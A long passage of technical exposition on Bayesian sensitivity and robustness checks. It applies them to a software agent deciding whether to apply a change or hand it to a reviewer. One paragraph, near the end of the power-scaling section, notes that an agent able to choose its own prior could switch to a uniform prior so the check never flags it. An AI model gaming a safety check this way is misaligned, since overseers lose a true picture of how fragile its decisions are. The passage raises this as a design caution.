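Any β₀ that satisfies this inequality is an upper bound on the posterior mean, and under suitable conditions the smallest one is the exact maximum. For the class of priors with a mean of at most 0.5%, β₀ = 0.005 and β₁ = 0.995^50 satisfy the inequality after 50 clean changes, because L(θ) falls as θ rises. The posterior mean therefore cannot exceed 0.5%, as found earlier. A reviewer can verify the inequality without trusting the program that found β₀ and β₁. This matters in a safety check because an optimiser that misses the worst prior makes the decision look more robust than it is.

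### The breakdown point

The same equation gives the breakdown point. Instead of fixing ε and looking for the highest posterior mean, the checker sets λ to the threshold c = 1% and solves for ε. Two quantities matter:

D = m₀(c - ρ₀)

K = max over t of (t - c)(1 - t)^n = n^n (1 - c)^(n+1) / (n + 1)^(n+1)

D measures how far the base prior is from favouring the other action, and K is the strongest push a point mass can give in that direction. The maximum is at t = (1 + nc)/(n + 1). The action changes when εK equals (1 - ε)D, so the breakdown point is

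ε* = D/(D + K)

After 50 clean changes, D = 0.0796 × 0.000196 = 0.0000156 and K = 0.00436, so ε* is 0.36%. After 200 clean changes, m₀ is 0.0399 and ρ₀ is 0.249%, so D = 0.000300, K = 0.000243 and ε* rises to 55%.

| Clean changes | Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior | Range with ε = 10% | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98% | 0.41% to 1.46% | 0.36% |
| 75 | 0.66% | 0.24% to 1.04% | 8.9% |
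| 100 | 0.50% | 0.17% to 0.81% | 18% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 0.07% to 0.45% | 55% |

From the worst contaminant, a reviewer can see what someone would have to believe to reverse the decision. After 50 clean changes, a prior probability of 1 in 280 that the outage rate is 2.9% is enough, and many engineers would assign a higher one. After 200, it would take a prior probability of 55% that the rate is 1.5%, which a reviewer who knows the system could reasonably reject.

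The decision to hand over can be fragile too. An agent with the uniform prior hands over after 50 clean changes, and the contaminant that most easily reverses this is a point mass at zero, which represents the belief that these changes never cause outages. With m₀ = 1/51 and a posterior mean of 1.92%, giving this contaminant a weight of 1.8% is enough to make acting the better choice. This weight is about five times the breakdown point of the decision to act under the Jeffreys prior, but it is still small.

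### Reweighting the posterior

These calculations are simple because the example has one unknown and a short formula for the likelihood. For complicated models, an analyst often has only a large set of samples from the posterior. Watson and Holmes start from there. They consider all distributions within a Kullback–Leibler divergence C of the posterior, instead of going back to the prior, and look for the one with the highest expected loss for a given action a. This worst distribution has a simple form:

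π_worst(θ) ∝ π(θ | x) exp[λ L_a(θ)]

Here L_a(θ) is the loss from action a, and λ is a non-negative number that increases with C. The worst distribution is the posterior with extra weight on the values of θ where this loss is high. The ball surrounds the posterior, so it also allows for errors in the likelihood, and the analyst only needs to consider the unknowns that affect the loss.

To estimate the worst-case expected loss, the analyst gives each posterior sample θᵢ the weight exp[λ L_a(θᵢ)], rescales the weights to sum to one, and calculates the weighted average loss. Raising λ from zero gives the estimate for larger and larger balls. As λ increases, though, a few high-loss samples dominate the average and make the estimate unreliable. Watson and Holmes suggest stopping by the time 99% of the weight is on 1% of the samples. They call the choice of C an open problem.

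For the software agent with the Jeffreys prior, the method gives a breakdown radius of about 0.0001 after 50 clean changes and about 0.8 after 200. These radii are easier to judge if we convert the worst distribution back into a prior, which is possible here because multiplying the posterior by a function of θ has the same effect as multiplying the prior by it. After 50 clean changes, the altered prior has a mean outage rate of about 62%, compared with 50% for the Jeffreys prior. After 200, its mean is above 99%. The altered prior after 50 changes is no less reasonable than the Jeffreys prior, but nobody would deploy an agent if they believed the one after 200.

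Robert and Rousseau object to this method because, with a lot of data, the posterior is very concentrated, and a ball of fixed radius around it contains only distributions that nearly agree with it. This can give what they call a "fake impression of robustness" even when the model is badly wrong. In their example, the posterior is approximately normal with variance v/n and the loss is the squared error of an estimate. With C = 0.1, the worst expected loss at the posterior mean is only about 1.8 times v/n, whatever n is, so it goes to zero as data accumulate.

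Suppose an agent's monitor misses most outages, but the agent's model assumes that it catches all of them. After 10,000 clean entries, the posterior mean outage rate is 0.005%. The radius needed to reach the 1% threshold is almost 100, about a million times the radius after 50 entries, so the decision would appear extremely robust. Reweighting samples would not reveal the fault either. The largest outage rate among 10,000 posterior samples would typically be around 0.08%, and no set of weights can produce an average above the largest value. The check has to include the monitor's detection rate to find the fault.

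Robert and Rousseau also find it odd that every action has its own worst distribution. They accept this for evaluating an action someone has already proposed, and think the method makes most sense for choices between a few options. Whether an agent should act or hand over is such a choice. Robert and Rousseau suggest defining the neighbourhood by limits on some quantity of interest, or admitting only posteriors that can predict the actual data. Either would be easier to discuss with an engineer than a value of C.

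### Measuring the effect on the decision

The width of a posterior range is a poor guide to whether the decision is safe. Suppose a checker reports the probability that the outage rate exceeds 1%. Giacomini and colleagues credit Huber with a closed formula for the range of such a probability when the contaminating distribution can be arbitrary. The upper end comes from placing the contaminant at the rate above 1% that best fits the record. After 100 clean changes, with the Jeffreys base prior and ε = 10%, the probability ranges from 5% to 51%. The agent should still act under every prior in the class, because the value of acting depends only on the posterior mean, which is at most 0.81%.

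Conversely, a narrow range can include the threshold. After 50 clean changes, a contamination of only 0.4% lets the posterior mean range from 0.93% to just over 1%. This is a precise estimate of the outage rate, but the best action differs between the two ends of that range.

Comparing the ranges for each action separately can also mislead. Suppose the agent can apply the change in two ways that carry the same risk of an outage, but the second takes longer, which lowers its value by 0.1. After 50 clean changes and with ε = 10%, the first way is worth between -0.46 and 0.59, and the second between -0.56 and 0.49. The ranges overlap almost completely, although the first way is better under every prior. Watson and Holmes avoid this mistake by also looking at the difference in loss between two actions under the same distribution. In the software example, handing over is always worth 0, so the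 difference between applying the change and handing over is just the value of applying it.

How much the agent would lose by choosing wrongly also matters. Watson and Holmes distinguish decision robustness, where the best action stays the same, from loss robustness, where the expected loss of the chosen action changes little. One of their examples is a choice between schedules for breast cancer screening. Under their model, the best schedule was to start at age 59 and screen every 15 months, but a very small change to the model made another schedule better. Similar schedules had almost the same expected loss, so choosing the wrong one would have mattered little.

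For the software agent, the 0.4% contamination reverses the decision, but acting then loses only about 0.002 on average. With 10% contamination, acting could lose 0.46, and handing over could forgo 0.59. A check that reported only that the action changes would treat these cases alike and send both to a reviewer. If it also reported the largest possible loss, the reviewer could deal with the 10% case first.

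As well as finding the worst case in a neighbourhood, Watson and Holmes draw random weights for the posterior samples and count how often each action comes out best. In their fictitious decision about funding a vaccine, the existing policy had a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination, but its loss was much more variable. Vaccination became the better choice under the worst distributions in even a very small ball, while the existing policy still came out best more often under random reweighting. Random reweighting is a useful second check on an agent when the worst case looks contrived, but the result depends on how the weights are drawn, and it can average away the rare bad outcomes that the sensitivity analysis is meant to catch.

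### What more data do to the range

For well-behaved classes of priors, ranges shrink as data accumulate. DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981) showed that for their density-ratio class, the range of a posterior mean eventually becomes proportional to the posterior standard deviation. If the prior odds between any two values may be wrong by a factor of up to 4, the posterior mean can move by about 0.55 standard deviations in either direction.

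For contamination classes, the speed depends on the contaminants. Sivaganesan found that the possible error in the posterior mean falls at least as fast as 1/√n if the contaminants' densities have a common upper limit, and at least as fast as 1/n if the slopes of those densities do too. These results assume, among other things, that the base prior has a smooth, bounded density. Abraham and Cadre found that under the conditions where the excess loss falls as 1/n, the set of best actions narrows more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. This is because a small error in a continuous choice, such as the height of a dam, adds a loss roughly proportional to the square of the error.

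As data accumulate, the full posterior distribution can become more sensitive to the prior even while its mean becomes less sensitive. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (Cvetković and Lie, 2025) builds on Sprungk's result that a more concentrated posterior can be more sensitive to changes in the prior, when sensitivity is measured by the distance between whole distributions. In the software example, suppose the contaminant puts a 10% prior probability on changes never causing outages. That probability rises to 58% after 50 clean changes, 74% after 200 and 93% after 5,000. The contamination changes the posterior more and more, but its effect on the estimated outage rate shrinks because the base posterior and the contaminant are both close to zero. The growing distance therefore doesn't indicate a problem for a decision that depends only on the mean.

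More data do less to protect against an error in the likelihood. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) separate the two effects in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*. For the divergences they mainly consider, sensitivity to the posterior is proportional to the standard deviation of the expected cost across the plausible values of θ, so it is zero once θ is known. Sensitivity to the likelihood is proportional to the average standard deviation of the cost for a given θ, which usually stays above zero even when θ is known. If the agent knew the outage rate was exactly 0.2%, its posterior sensitivity would be zero. But the loss from each change would still be either -1 or 99, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the next change might not behave like the earlier ones.

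## Quick diagnostics based on small changes to the prior

Finding a posterior range requires an optimisation for every decision, which may be too slow for a model with many unknowns. A faster option is to measure the local sensitivity, which is the rate at which the answer changes when the prior changes slightly. This takes little extra computation once the original analysis is done, but it only describes what happens close to the base prior.

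### The derivative as a covariance

Suppose the prior p(θ | ω) has an adjustable parameter ω, such as the a of a beta prior. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, define the local sensitivity of a posterior mean E[g(θ)] as its derivative with respect to ω at the base value. They restate an older result that makes it easy to compute:

dE[g(θ)]/dω = Cov(g(θ), s(θ)), where s(θ) = ∂ log p(θ | ω)/∂ω

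The covariance is over the current posterior. The formula holds because a small increase dω multiplies the prior density at each θ by 1 + s(θ)dω. The posterior mean is a ratio of two integrals. The numerator grows by E[gs]dω and the denominator by E[s]dω, both relative to the denominator's original value. The ratio therefore changes by (E[gs] - E[g]E[s])dω, which is the covariance times dω. An analyst who already has posterior draws only has to evaluate g and s at each draw.

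For a beta prior, the derivative of the log prior with respect to a is log θ plus a constant. With the Jeffreys prior and 50 clean changes, the covariance of θ and log θ is 0.0194. The posterior mean is 0.98%, so by the formula, the mean should reach the 1% threshold when a rises from 0.5 to 0.5101. An exact calculation gives the same value.

The formula can also measure sensitivity to the data. *poscosea*, a 2026 software package, computes how a posterior mean responds to the weight on each observation, using the covariance with that observation's log-likelihood. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) measures an observation's influence by the posterior variance of its log-likelihood. By this measure, if one of the 50 changes had caused an outage, that entry would be about 1,500 times as influential as a clean one under the Jeffreys prior, so a checker should first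 confirm that the entry is correct.

### Why some local measures mislead

Instead of varying one parameter, a checker could look for the small change in the whole prior that has the largest effect. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, studied measures of the form

s = lim (change in the posterior)/(change in the prior)

as the change in the prior shrinks to zero. If total variation distance measures both changes and the prior may move towards any other distribution, the largest value of s is L(θ̂)/m. Here L(θ̂) is the probability of the data under the best-fitting θ, and m is their probability under the base prior.

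Like other distances between whole posteriors, this measure can grow with the amount of data, which makes it a poor warning sign. For the software agent with the Jeffreys prior, it rises from 12.6 after 50 clean changes to 25 after 200, even though the decision to act becomes much more robust. The worst direction is a point mass at an outage rate of zero, which only makes acting look safer.

Gustafson and Wasserman showed that excluding point masses does not solve the problem, because smooth priors close to the base prior can produce the same growth. They solved it by restricting the alternatives to normal distributions and multiplying the base density by a small power of the ratio of the alternative density to the base density. The table gives the resulting measure for a standard normal prior and observations with variance 1.

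| Observations | Sample mean 0 | Sample mean 2 | Sample mean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.999 | 3.774 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.361 | 1.397 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.313 |

Sensitivity now falls as data accumulate and rises when the data lie far from the centre of the prior. With a sample mean of 4, sensitivity takes 100 observations to fall to the level it reaches after 5 observations with a sample mean of 1.

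When there are several unknowns, Gustafson and Wasserman arrange the measures in a matrix that shows how much each unknown's prior affects each unknown's posterior. They worry most when the quantity of interest depends heavily on the prior for a nuisance parameter, because people usually think less carefully about that prior. The monitor's detection rate is a nuisance parameter of this kind.

Gustafson, in *Local sensitivity of posterior expectations*, found that such measures depend heavily on how one measures the size of a change in the prior, and characterised the Jeffreys prior as the one to which inference is least sensitive. But the software agent's estimate after 50 clean changes is so close to the threshold that its decision can reverse even when the estimate is not very sensitive to the prior.

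### Derivatives for faster approximations

Many large models use variational Bayes instead of simulation. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions with parameters η and finds the member closest to the posterior. Giordano and colleagues derived the local sensitivity of this approximation:

dE[g(θ)]/dω = G H⁻¹ Fᵀ

G is the rate at which the mean of g changes with η. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fitting objective at its minimum, and F measures how a change in ω shifts the slope of that objective. The resulting derivative can be more accurate than the approximation's own covariances. A common form of the approximation treats the unknowns as independent, so its covariances would imply that the prior on one unknown never affects the estimate of another. The derivative includes this effect because changing one prior shifts the whole fit.

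The method works only if the approximate means stay close to the true ones as the prior changes. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan know of no practical way to check this except to compare the results with those of a slower, more accurate method. A safety check that relied on the fast version would therefore need to be compared with simulation occasionally.

*Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (Giordano, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to changes in a prior's shape by computing an influence function, which gives the effect of raising the prior density at each point. If the log density can change by at most δ at any point, the worst change raises it by δ wherever the influence is positive and lowers it by δ elsewhere. For the software agent with the Jeffreys prior, making outage rates above the current estimate about 2% more probable and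 lower rates about 2% less probable (δ = 0.02) is roughly enough to reverse the decision.

Their study of gene activity in mice illustrates why the prior's shape matters. The model grouped genes into clusters, and one prior parameter controlled how many clusters to expect. Varying that parameter so that the expected number ranged from 2 to 50 changed the probability that any two genes belonged together by at most about 0.03. Changing the prior's shape in a way chosen with the influence function had effects about ten times as large, though still too small to alter the scientific conclusions. Evaluating the derivative was roughly ten times faster than refitting the model.

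### Power-scaling

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, developed a check that analysts can add to an existing model with few changes, and released it as the R package priorsense. The check raises the prior density to a power α close to 1, which weakens the prior if α is below 1 and strengthens it if α is above 1. A normal prior keeps its mean, while its standard deviation is multiplied by α^(-1/2). Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(αa - α + 1, αb - α + 1).

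The procedure has five steps.

1. Take draws θ₁, ..., θ_S from the posterior under the base prior.
2. Give each draw the weight p(θᵢ)^(α-1). The new posterior is proportional to p(θ)^α p(x | θ) and the old one to p(θ) p(x | θ), so this is their ratio.
3. Stabilise the weights, because a few very large ones could dominate the result. Pareto smoothed importance sampling fits a standard curve to the largest weights and warns the user if the estimate is still unreliable. If it is, a further method adapts the draws.
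4. Compare the weighted draws with the unweighted ones. The checker can look at a quantity such as the mean, or at the distance between the two cumulative distributions on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat with the weights p(x | θᵢ)^(α-1), which scale the likelihood. This is roughly like changing the number of observations, so α = 0.8 turns 50 clean changes into 40.

The sensitivity score is the rate at which the distance grows per doubling of α, and Kallioinen and colleagues treat a score of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, 0.05 corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations. For means, the covariance formula gives the rate as ln 2 times the posterior covariance between the quantity and the log prior.

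Scaling the prior and the likelihood separately helps to find the cause of a problem.

| Sensitivity to the prior | Sensitivity to the likelihood | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The data dominate |
| High | High | The prior and the data may conflict |
| High | Low | The data are uninformative relative to the prior |

*Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025), a study of young psychiatric inpatients with autism, shows the first pattern. Its main parameter scored 0.001 for the prior and 0.385 for the likelihood.

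Kallioinen and colleagues found a conflict between the prior and the data in a regression that predicts body fat from 13 measurements. They gave every coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which seemed reasonable, and nothing looked wrong with the estimates. But the coefficient for wrist circumference had a sensitivity score of 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood, while no other coefficient scored above 0.03 for the prior. Strengthening the prior moved the wrist estimate towards zero, and strengthening the likelihood moved it away from zero.

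The cause was a difference in scale. Wrist circumference varies far less between people than abdomen circumference (a variance of 0.83 against 102.65), so its coefficient has to be larger in magnitude, and the prior was pulling it towards zero. Matching the priors to the spread of each measurement moved the wrist coefficient from -1.45 to -1.86 and reduced its prior score to 0.00.

Their example of uninformative data comes from a model that classifies banknotes as genuine or counterfeit. The measurements separated the two groups perfectly, so the data put no upper limit on the size of the coefficients, and only the prior limited it. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, and four had likelihood scores below 0.05.

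### The software decision under power-scaling

The table gives the posterior mean outage rate after 50 clean changes for three base priors. Beta(1, 199) is based on 200 comparable changes with one outage.

| Base prior | No scaling | Prior, α = 0.8 | Prior, α = 1.25 | Likelihood, α = 0.8 | Likelihood, α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.98% | 1.17% | 0.74% | 1.22% | 0.79% |
| Uniform | 1.92% | 1.92% | 1.92% | 2.38% | 1.55% |
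| Beta(1, 199) | 0.40% | 0.48% | 0.33% | 0.42% | 0.38% |

With the Jeffreys prior, any α below about 0.98, including 0.8, changes the decision from acting to handing over. With Beta(1, 199), the agent should keep acting until α falls to about 0.24. Extrapolating from the derivative at α = 1 puts this limit at about 0.15, which overstates the safety margin.

The general-purpose distance score would not separate these two cases. Both priors score about 0.3, far above the 0.05 threshold, because both have a real effect on the posterior, but only the Jeffreys prior leaves the decision in doubt. A checker should therefore report the α at which the action changes. This fits Kallioinen and colleagues' advice that, in complex models, analysts should focus on the quantities that matter.

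The table of interpretations can mislead here too. The problem is that 50 clean changes are too few, but the table suggests a conflict because the Jeffreys prior and the likelihood both score above 0.05. Strengthening either one lowers the estimated outage rate, whereas in the body fat example they moved the estimate in opposite directions. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a researcher expects an event in about 1 of 1,000 observations and has seen none in 100.

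The uniform prior has a density of 1 everywhere, so raising it to a power leaves it unchanged. Its score is therefore exactly zero, and the check can never flag it. The result looks like a case where the data dominate, even though replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior would reverse the decision. One remedy is to write the prior in terms of the log-odds of an outage, log(θ/(1 - θ)), where the uniform prior is no longer flat. Power-scaling then turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(αa, αb), and α = 0.5 turns the uniform prior into the Jeffreys prior.

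Weakening a prior can raise or lower an estimate depending on the scale used to write the model. Weakening the Jeffreys prior to α = 0.8 raises the estimate to 1.17% on the probability scale but lowers it to 0.79% on the log-odds scale, so a checker should try more than one scale.

### Tests for prior-data conflict

In *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) describe conflict between prior and data as the true value lying in the tails of the prior. Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov published a test in 2006 that compares the data with the prior's predictions. It computes the prior probability of a result at least as improbable as the actual one, and a very small value indicates conflict.

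Under Beta(1, 199), the chance of no outages in 50 changes is 80%, so a record with none is consistent with the prior. The chance of three or more outages is only 0.8%. If three occurred, the posterior mean would be 1.6%, although 6% of the recorded changes had failed. The agent would hand over at either rate, but an engineer should find out why the earlier changes predicted these outages so poorly.

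Al-Labadi and Evans connect prior-data conflict to sensitivity through the relative belief ratio, which is the posterior density of a value divided by its prior density. Moving a small weight from the base prior to an alternative prior Q changes this ratio at a rate proportional to 1 - m_Q/m, where m_Q and m are the probabilities that Q and the base prior gave to the data. If the base prior predicted the data well, m_Q/m cannot be much greater than 1 for any Q. With a Beta(1, 199) base prior, m_Q/m is at most 1.25 when there are no outages but can reach 37 when there are three.

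A decision can still be unsafe when the test finds no conflict. Here the test finds none with either the Jeffreys or the uniform prior, yet the two priors lead to different actions. Under the Jeffreys prior, zero outages in 50 changes ties with 50 outages as the most probable result. Under the uniform prior, every number of outages is equally probable, so the test can never find a conflict.

### What small changes miss

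Power-scaling cannot move a prior's centre without also changing something else, so it would not test whether an expert's best guess was wrong. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest adding a method that shifts the mean. Power-scaling also cannot introduce a possibility that the prior excludes, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so an agent whose prior rules out failures on the last day of the month would pass the check.

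Checks based on small changes to the prior can also miss large effects. Kallioinen and colleagues reanalysed a trial of a treatment for ear infections in 50 children, using several priors for how much the children differed from each other. When they used a deliberately unreasonable prior, the check flagged the parameter with that prior, which scored 0.10, but the treatment effects scored 0.01 or less. One of those effects was -1.14 under the unreasonable prior and -1.55 under a reasonable one. Someone who checked only the treatment effects would have missed the problem.

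Power-scaling is also difficult to apply to most AI agents because it needs a prior to scale. *Power-scaled Bayesian Inference with Score-based Generative Models* (2025) applies it to a prior that a neural network had learned from examples of underground rock layers, using powers from 0.25 to 1.5. Low powers gave more varied and less coherent layers. Unlike that network, a language model was not trained to represent a prior. Changing a language model's sampling temperature also raises the probability of each possible next token to a power, but it acts on predictions that already combine the prior with the data. Before using power-scaling, a checker would have to fit an explicit prior to the model's answers.

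Kallioinen and colleagues caution against repeatedly adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. They changed the body fat prior because it was more restrictive than intended, and say that a prior based on real knowledge might have been worth keeping. This caution matters more for an agent that can choose its own prior, or that developers train to pass the check. Such an agent could switch to a uniform prior and never trigger a warning, regardless of how the switch affected its decisions. The designer should therefore set the prior before running the check, and allow later changes only for reasons other than the check's result.

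## Choosing an action when the priors disagree

Suppose again that the software agent starts from the Jeffreys prior, has seen 50 clean changes, and allows a 10% weight on any other prior. Its posterior mean for the outage rate is then between 0.41% and 1.46%. Applying the change is worth between -0.46 and +0.59, and handing it over is worth 0. Some priors in the class favour applying the change and others favour handing it over, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between them. Two of the best-known rules lead to opposite choices here.

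### Preparing for the worst prior

The Γ-minimax rule, which Herbert Robbins proposed in the early 1950s, judges a plan by its expected loss under whichever prior in Γ makes that loss largest. A plan δ specifies an action for every possible record. Let r(π, δ) be its expected loss under the prior π, averaged over the unknown θ and over the records that θ might produce. The rule selects the plan that attains

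min_δ max_{π ∈ Γ} r(π, δ)

Economists often state it in terms of gains and call it Γ-maximin.

Conditional Γ-minimax applies the same idea after the data arrive. The agent updates every prior in Γ and takes the action whose worst posterior expected loss is smallest. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) use it in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* to choose a path for interest rates when the data fit several accounts of how the economy would respond. In the software example, applying the change is worth -0.46 at worst and handing over is always worth 0, so the agent hands over. Planning before seeing the record gives the same action here, but the two versions can lead to different actions in other problems.

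*Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic, 2022) places the rule between two older ones. If Γ contains a single prior, the agent minimises expected loss under that prior, as an ordinary Bayesian would. If Γ contains every prior, none can be worse than one that puts all its probability on the worst value of θ, because expected loss under any prior is an average over values of θ. The agent therefore minimises its expected loss at the worst θ, which is Abraham Wald's minimax rule.

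Wald's rule would make the software agent useless, because it would hand over after any record. Any plan that sometimes applies the change has a negative expected value at some outage rate above 1%, while always handing over is worth 0. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) mentions that minimax loss gives similarly trivial advice about whether to adopt a treatment. Updating doesn't help, because if the record was possible under every θ, updating the set of all priors gives back the set of all priors (Lim and Park, 2026, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*).

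A smaller class of priors makes the worst-case rule less extreme, but following it can still mean giving up a large gain to avoid a small loss. After 75 clean changes, the range with 10% contamination is 0.24% to 1.04%, so applying the change is worth between -0.04 and +0.76. A worst-case agent still hands over, and may forgo up to 0.76 to avoid an expected loss of 0.04.

### The least favourable prior

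A prior is least favourable if the best response to it has a higher expected loss than the best response to any other prior in the class. *Teaching decision theory proof strategies using a crowdsourcing problem* (2019) restates a shortcut for finding one when the class contains every prior. If the best response to some prior has the same expected loss at every value of θ, that prior is least favourable.

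Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic describe a game in which an opponent chooses the prior and the statistician chooses the plan. If the order of play doesn't matter, the Γ-minimax plan is the Bayes plan for the least favourable prior. An agent that plans for the worst case then behaves like an ordinary Bayesian with one pessimistic prior.

The least favourable prior may be one that nobody believes. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic consider an instrument that measures an unknown quantity with noise of variance 1. The quantity lies between -m and m and has a fixed probability of being exactly zero. If that probability is 50% and m is below about 2.28, the least favourable prior puts the other 50% entirely on the two endpoints. With m = 2, an agent using this prior treats -2, 0 and 2 as the only possible values, and estimates 0.65 from a measurement of 1.

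Lim and Park use this to test whether a minimax rule is credible. They find the least favourable prior, update it on the actual data, and ask whether it would be reasonable to act on the result. The software agent passes more easily than the measurement example because one least favourable choice puts the doubtful 10% on an outage rate of 3.4%, which many engineers would find believable.

### Minimising regret

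An action's regret under a prior is the amount by which it falls short of the best action under that prior. Jafari Jozani and Jafari Tabrizi (2013), in *Intrinsic posterior regret gamma-minimax estimation for the exponential family of distributions*, choose the action whose largest regret over the priors in Γ is smallest.

| Action | Worst expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the change | -0.46 | 0.46 |
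| Hand over | 0 | 0.59 |

If the agent applies the change, its largest possible regret is 0.46, under the prior that leads to an outage rate of 1.46%. If it hands over, it may miss a benefit of 0.59. The agent should therefore apply the change under the regret rule but hand over under the worst-case rule. The rules differ because only the regret rule counts a missed benefit as a loss.

When the values of two actions change linearly with θ, minimising regret amounts to using the midpoint of the posterior range as the estimate. The midpoint here is 0.935%, just below the 1% threshold. This makes the rule less conservative, but it still depends only on the two most extreme priors, regardless of where the more plausible ones lie.

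An agent that may randomise can reduce its largest regret further. If it applies the change with probability 56%, its regret is at most 0.26 under any prior in the class. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that in some problems a random choice is the only optimal one. However, few operators would want an agent to decide at random whether to change a production system, and a reviewer who saw a single decision could not tell whether the agent had followed the rule.

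The choice of action also depends on the benchmark for regret. Lim and Park compare an action with what someone who knew θ would have done, which is a higher standard than the best action under the same prior. By that standard, the largest regret in the example is about 0.86 for applying the change and 0.79 for handing over, so the agent should hand over after all. This regret includes the loss from not knowing θ as well as the loss from using the wrong prior. An instruction to "minimise the largest regret" must therefore specify the benchmark to settle even this simple decision.

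Regret is a more attractive criterion when data cannot settle part of the problem. In *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023) average over the quantities for which data can correct the prior, and take the worst case only over the rest. They used this method to decide whether to offer job training to young people in Germany, based on 14 trials of other programmes.

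The same approach works for the earlier case of a monitor that catches an unknown share of outages, with a Beta(1, 199) prior for the recorded rate and 50 clean entries. For each possible recorded rate, the agent finds the largest regret of each action over the true rates consistent with it, then averages these regrets over the posterior. It should apply the change if it knows the monitor catches at least about 30% of outages, while a worst-case agent would need to know it catches at least the 40% found earlier.

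### Keeping every defensible option

Some rules return a set of acceptable actions instead of a single choice. Isaac Levi called an action E-admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one prior in the class. Peter Walley's criterion of maximality removes an action only if some other action is better under every prior.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules using six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%.

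| Bet | Heads | Tails | Range of expected value | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | no | yes |
| 6 | 4.1 | -0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | no | no |

A worst-case agent takes bet 5, because its certain 2.35 is higher than the lowest expected value of any other bet. But bet 5 is not the best choice at any probability in the range, so a worst-case agent can choose an action that no defensible prior recommends. The agent could do better by taking bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 otherwise, which has an expected value of 2.4 however the coin is weighted. Bet 5 counts as maximal only because no single bet has a higher expected value at every probability in the range.

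The two criteria give the same result when there are only two options. In the software example, both actions are acceptable after 50 clean changes, and only applying the change is acceptable after 100. This is close to what a check requires, because the decision depends on the prior if more than one action remains. The set of acceptable actions shrinks as evidence narrows the class, whereas the worst-case rule usually gives a single answer even under complete ignorance.

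Testing a few options for maximality takes little computation, but the number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, reaching 9,900 for 100 options. Troffaes suggests starting with a cruder screen that removes any option whose highest expected value is below another's lowest. For 100 options, this screen requires only 200 expected values, and it never removes a maximal option.

An agent can't carry out a set of actions, though. Iskandar (2026) notes in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that criteria that return a set need a further convention for picking one action. The obvious convention for an agent is to hand the decision to someone else, provided someone is available to take it.

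### The case for worst-case rules

The best-known argument for treating unknown probabilities differently from known ones comes from Daniel Ellsberg. In his 1961 thought experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that black is less likely than red, and the second implies that it is more likely, so no single prior fits both. A worst-case agent makes both choices, because red has a one-third chance of winning while black could have none, and "black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance while "red or yellow" could have as little as one third.

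Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed axioms for this behaviour in 1989. Under the usual independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of the two the agent prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has a guaranteed payoff. They also assume that an agent who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one, since the mixture can act as a hedge. Together with standard assumptions about ordering and continuity, their axioms hold exactly when the agent maximises its lowest expected utility over some set of priors.

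The theorem does not show that an agent should act on the worst prior in a class that a checker drew up, because the theorem's set of priors comes from the agent's own preferences. That set reflects how much the agent dislikes ambiguity as well as what its evidence allows. Many people make Ellsberg's choices, but Bayesians can reply that those people are making a mistake.

### The Bayesian replies

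One Bayesian objection is that a worst-case agent may refuse free information. Suppose the agent estimates the outage rate at 0.8%, so applying the change is worth 0.2. It can first run a free scanner that flags half of all harmless changes and between 50% and 90% of harmful ones. After a flag, the outage probability is between 0.8% and 1.43%, so a worst-case agent hands over the decision. Without a flag, the probability is between 0.16% and 0.8%, so the agent applies the change, which is still worth 0.2 at worst. Judged by these worst cases, the scan can only reduce the value the agent expects, so the agent would rather not run it. Yet if the scanner does catch 90% of harmful changes, acting on its results is worth 0.42 on average, about twice as much as ignoring them.

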